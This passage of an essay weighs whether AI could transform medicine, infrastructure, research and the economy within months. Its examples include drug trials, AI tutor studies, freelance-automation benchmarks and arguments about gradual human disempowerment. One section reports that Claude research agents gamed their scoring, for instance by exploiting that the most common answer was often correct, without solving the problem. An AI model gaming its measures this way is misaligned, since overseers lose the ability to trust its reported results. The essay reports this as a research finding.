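A much better drug can get through trials faster because its effect is easier to detect. If the effect is twice as large, a trial needs about a quarter as many patients. The leukaemia drug imatinib is the classic example. In Druker, Talpaz and colleagues' (2001) *Efficacy and safety of a specific inhibitor of the BCR-ABL tyrosine kinase in chronic myeloid leukemia*, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses. US regulators approved imatinib in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient had taken it. AI that regularly found drugs this good would transform medicine, but approval on imatinib's timeline would still take years rather than months.

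Researchers can also save time by measuring something that changes early, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting to see who falls ill or dies, but the early measure may mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo*, found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. AI could find better early measures, but someone has to follow real patients to the final outcome at least once to learn whether a measure can be trusted.

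Simulations of patients can rule out bad doses, replace some animal tests and help choose which patients to enrol in trials. But a simulation accurate enough to replace Phase 3 trials would need to predict how a new molecule affects every organ over months or years, and much of that biology is still unknown. AI would probably have to run many experiments to learn it before regulators had reason to accept the simulation.

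Changed rules and more money have saved the most time so far. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, after years of research on related viruses. American regulators authorised it that December. Governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the phases of testing overlapped, and the disease was so common that a trial of 30,000 people produced a result within months. So even with almost instant design, a worldwide emergency and nearly unlimited money, the process took eleven months.

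Treatment can improve faster still if the drug already exists. In March 2020, British hospitals began testing dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, on Covid-19 patients. Three months later, the researchers announced that it cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and hospitals adopted it almost immediately. The full results are in the RECOVERY Collaborative Group's (2021) *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*. AI that searched all existing drugs for overlooked uses might find similar treatments, and this is the most realistic way for it to save many lives within months. But the dexamethasone trial was quick partly because patients with severe Covid-19 die or recover within weeks. The trial in van Dyck and colleagues' (2023) *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* followed patients for 18 months to show that a drug slowed their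 decline by 27%.

### When knowledge isn't what is missing

Many problems persist even though people already know how to solve them. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that measles killed about 107,500 people in 2023, mostly young children who were not fully vaccinated. A better vaccine, such as one that needs no refrigeration, might help, but the main obstacles are too few clinics, too little money, armed conflict and distrust.

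Education shows what happens when a capable AI is already available. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported differing results in 2026. In Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons for eight weeks, and their mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That is more than a year of typical progress there, and would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger pupils gained the most.

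In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested an AI tutor added to Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the website without it. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that access to an AI tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

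The Sierra Leone gain came within two months, which counts against the claim that institutions always need decades. But the three results differ far more than you would expect if the quality of the AI decided the outcome. A better AI tutor can't teach students who never open it, though it might be more engaging and so get used more. Spreading the Sierra Leone method would also require devices, electricity and teachers who know how to lead such lessons.

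Building projects face both physical and human delays. SunZia, a power line of about 890 kilometres that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, was first proposed in 2006, and construction began in 2023. For most of those 17 years, the developers knew how to build it but were still raising money and settling the route with landowners, the military, conservation groups and several public agencies. New power stations also face long waits. *Queued Up* (Rand and colleagues, 2024), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Of the projects that had requested a connection between 2000 and 2018, only 19% were running by the end of 2023.

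AI could shorten parts of this. Grid operators must calculate how each new power station would affect the rest of the network, and software can do much of that work. AI could also draft permit applications, or search thousands of possible routes for the one likely to draw the fewest objections. But an official must still review the application and may be legally required to consult the public, and opponents can still go to court.

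Countries that approve power lines differently build them faster. China began building the Changji–Guquan line, more than 3,000 kilometres long, in 2016, and it was carrying power in 2019. The difference reflects how much say each country gives people along the route and who bears the cost, and has little to do with engineering knowledge. Even with all the approvals in hand, China needed about three years to build the line.

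### Routes nobody has thought of

Someone who expects AI to transform the world within months can object that all these delays come from methods humans invented. A far more capable AI might make drug trials and new power lines unnecessary, rather than just speeding them up, in ways nobody can predict.

Events in 2026 support this objection. In July, forecasters expected no proof of the Riemann hypothesis until the 2040s, but it arrived in November. Mowshowitz reports that after the proof, a prediction market's odds that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, though he thinks the market overreacted. Still, people who were so wrong about mathematics should be less sure about what AI could find in biology or engineering.

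Some inventions already get around social obstacles. *Accelerating transmission capacity expansion by using advanced conductors in existing right-of-way* (Chojkiewicz et al., 2024) explains that replacing the wires on existing towers with better ones can roughly double a power line's capacity. The owner doesn't need a new route, which avoids most disputes with landowners. AI might find many more such shortcuts, but a way around one obstacle often leads to another caused by incentives. Better wires have existed for years, and American power companies have been slow to use them, partly because regulators let them earn more from building new lines.

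Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A trial can definitely test whether a drug prevents dementia, but it takes years. In the time one trial takes, an AI can learn from millions of attempts at a proof. It could avoid the wait only if existing data already contained the answer. Sometimes they do, and a better mind could find what everyone else has missed. Otherwise, the AI runs into Amodei's limit on data, and someone has to do a new experiment.

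Safety testing sets a similar limit. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A company with enough money can enrol them all at once, but if the harm appears only after five years of use, enrolling more people won't reveal it sooner. Society could accept the risk and use the drug anyway, as people with fatal diseases often want to. That might be the right decision and could save years, but AI can inform the decision without making it less risky.

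People also disagree about what would count as solving a social problem. Cheaper housing, for example, helps tenants but lowers the value of their neighbours' homes. An AI could design a better compromise, such as compensating homeowners out of the gains, and might explain it more persuasively than any politician. It could also help a government impose its preferred answer, which would be faster than reaching agreement, but the people who lost out would hardly consider the problem solved.

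## Whether humans would become irrelevant

An AI that did everyone's job would make people irrelevant in a different sense from one that imposed its decisions on them. Step 5 of the strong claim, that people no longer matter to the work of the world, can mean three things:

- AI research doesn't need people.
- The economy doesn't need their labour.
- People no longer decide what happens.

Each of these can be true without the others. Medieval lords needed their serfs' labour but gave them little say. Pensioners today do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers, and governments are wary of cutting their pensions.

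### AI research without people

A laboratory would stop needing people if AI chose research directions at least as well as people do and nobody had to check the results. TasteVal found that Claude makes better use of scarce chips than experts do, but people had set the research questions.

Anthropic came closer to testing judgement in real work by studying 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn. The moments came from sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the next step proposed by the best model of April 2026 to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

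The comparison favours the models because it uses moments where the researcher's next step was weak, so even an equally skilled model would look much better. Anthropic ran a second test, using moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, to check the judge for bias. The models won only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring other Claudes.

Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of how a model would do across all decisions. Suppose researchers choose badly one time in ten. A model that made the better suggestion in 64% of those cases and 20% of the rest would do so about 24% of the time overall. It would do so more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of cases. So in the spring of 2026 Claude could not have replaced the researchers, who still had to judge when to follow its suggestions.

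The safety project's headline result, in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two researchers closed 23%, also understates how much people mattered. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, nine Claude agents worked in parallel for five days and shared their findings on a forum. The two researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, so their 23% shows how well existing methods worked rather than what people could invent in the same time. The agents did invent methods, and some succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

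People chose the problem and the scoring, and gave each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made slower progress. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In a mathematics version of the test, for example, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

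Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing measures that agents can't game. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests of common failures, such as deception. The best methods Claude found beat experienced researchers' ideas on average, and one still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, so the earlier failure at a larger scale was not a permanent limit. But somebody had to build those tests, and Anthropic calls it "enormously challenging" to measure success in alignment research, the work of making AI behave as people intend.

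People's share of the work is increasingly limited to deciding what counts as success, much as Anthropic's engineers now spend more time reviewing code than writing it. One employee said that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". On days when everything breaks, the same employee no longer understands what they have been doing. Such people may still be necessary, but they are losing the knowledge they need to check the AI's work.

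### When understanding is the goal

AI has already made mathematicians question their purpose. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration opposing AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems. Their central argument, quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for gaining conceptual understanding and insight.

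In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new method that other mathematicians could learn. An AI can produce a correct proof that teaches nobody anything. The declaration warns that the "mass production" of such proofs endangers the human culture of mathematics, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Peter Scholze, one of the medallists, had already told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that the goal of mathematics is human understanding, so it can thrive only in a community of human researchers.

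If Scholze is right about the goal, no AI can make people irrelevant to mathematics, because nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value lies in understanding but thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians working together, which would leave them plenty to do.

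The medallists see mathematics as a test case for the whole of society, but their argument carries over only to activities where the point is to do them yourself, such as learning a language or playing chess. A patient who wants a cure doesn't mind if no human understands how it works. Even if mathematicians still had a purpose, fewer of them might be paid for their work, because universities and governments employ them partly for results that other people can use, and AI might supply those more cheaply.

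### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work AI can complete to a professional standard. It uses 240 real projects, including product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Half took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

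| Best result for each model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last two figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the mid-2026 tests added a second agent to criticise the first one's work, and allowed Fable 5 up to 24 hours and usually $150 per project. Some of the steep rise therefore comes from better tools and more computing, not just better models.

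The 41% figure is not the share of jobs AI can do, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. A job also includes finding out what the client wants, but in the index this is already written down.

A client also doesn't know in advance which four projects in ten will be good enough, so someone has to check all ten. AI was bad at this in mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that agreed with people about older models but overstated the success of two newer ones by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, and a judge had to open the model to notice. As long as checking remains this hard, people will have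 work even on projects where AI produces most of the output.

Employment data so far show job losses in one group of workers rather than a general collapse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for firm-wide changes. More experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

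*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel et al., 2025) found no discernible disruption across the American workforce in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The two findings are compatible, because young programmers and customer service staff are a small part of the workforce. But both studies cover a period when the best agent could complete 2.5% of the freelance projects, so they are weak evidence about how agents that complete 41% will affect employment.

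### Comparative advantage and wages

People could keep their jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 20 designs or teach four lessons in an hour, while a person can produce one design or teach two lessons. The AI is 20 times as productive at designing but only twice as productive at teaching.

Now suppose a town has one hour of AI time and two hours of the person's time. If the AI teaches and the person designs, the town gets four lessons and two designs. If they swap, it gets four lessons and 20 designs. The person should teach, because the town gives up half a design for each lesson the person teaches and five designs for each lesson the AI teaches. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in teaching. Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up to do a task, rather than on who does it best.

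The economist Noah Smith (2024) used this principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people could still earn good wages alongside superior machines. His argument depends on AI time being scarce, so that every hour an AI spends on one job could have gone to other valuable work. The table shows what happens in the example if AI time becomes 100 times cheaper.

| | AI time is scarce | AI time is plentiful |
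|---|---|---|
| Price of one hour of AI time | $200 | $2 |
| Price of a design | $10 | $0.10 |
| Cost of a lesson from the AI | $50 | $0.50 |
| Most the person can earn in an hour of teaching | $100 | $1 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in both columns. But nobody will pay a person $50 for a lesson when an AI offers an equally good one for 50 cents.

At $1 an hour, an hour's pay still buys ten designs, because designs have become cheaper too. But AI can't make everything much cheaper. Land is limited, and data centre owners may bid for the same land and electricity as everyone else. Nobody can live on that wage if rent and food cost what they did before.

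Machines have already made working horses irrelevant. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines had taken over much of their work. After petrol vehicles arrived, the number fell below two million by 1924. Clark observes that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would have been too low to pay for its feed.

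Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the model, as the amount of compute grows, a person's wage approaches the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Some people may still have jobs, but the economy could function without their work.

None of this is likely within months. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so it will stay scarce for a while if demand grows as fast. Replacing plumbers and nurses would also require many capable robots. Even in the long run, customers may insist on a human for some things. Many people would rather hear a live musician or have a person care for their mother, and they could spend more on such services if AI made everything else cheap.

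People could lose their wages without becoming poor, because total output in Restrepo's model grows with the supply of compute, so there would be more to share. Someone who owned shares in the AI companies, or received payments from a public fund that owned them, might live better than any worker today. Whether most people get such an income depends on who makes the rules for distributing it.

### Losing influence without an explosion

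Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of those rules without an intelligence explosion, a coup or any AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because these systems have always depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers willing to carry out orders.

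AI could gradually remove companies' and governments' dependence on workers. A company might replace its staff with AI because its rivals have done so. As wages fall, a growing share of government revenue comes from AI companies instead of workers, which gives the government more reason to favor the companies over workers. The companies can then spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change. Each decision may look sensible to the person who makes it, but Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with people permanently unable to control their own societies, even though nobody chose that outcome.

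Oil states are a partial precedent for governments that don't depend on their citizens' work. Governments that live on oil revenue often answer less to their citizens than governments that have to tax them. But Norway, which discovered its large oil fields in 1969, stayed a democracy and put much of the money into a public fund. It already had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that governments can have reasons to answer to their citizens besides depending on their work.

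The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that law, ownership and consent let people stay in charge if they choose to. AI systems can't vote, hold public office or own property. Every data centre belongs to a person or to an organisation that people control, and a legislature can tax it, regulate it or shut it down. Pensioners show that voters can protect their interests without working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. AI could also strengthen citizens' control, for example by explaining a 1,000-page bill to anyone who asks.

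The weakness of this reply is that people can keep the legal authority to decide while AI in effect makes the decisions. An official who must approve 480 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. She can reject any of them, but she will rarely know which ones she should reject. If her office has also lost the staff who once did the work, rejecting every recommendation is no longer practical.

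Pensioners are also safer than people in a fully automated economy would be, because the workers who fund their pensions have parents and expect to grow old, and the soldiers who protect the state are citizens too. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some will refuse. AI could remove that check. Anthropic warns that if AI lets 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, a government could also use it to watch its whole population.

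Law and ownership can therefore keep people in charge, but only if people use them before losing their bargaining power. A society could require that humans command its police and army, spread the ownership of AI companies widely, and keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. These measures are much easier to pass while strikes still cause disruption and governments still need people's taxes. Competition makes them harder to pass, because a country that keeps humans in roles where they are slow or expensive may fall behind one that doesn't.

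Gradual disempowerment would probably take years or decades, so it doesn't support the strong claim's timeline of months. But it could happen even if AI progress never became self-sustaining, as long as AI eventually became good enough to replace most people's work. A sudden explosion would create a different risk. Most of today's voters, owners and legislators would still hold their legal powers six months later, since, as Anthropic notes, AI "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates", but they would have very little time to work out how to use them.
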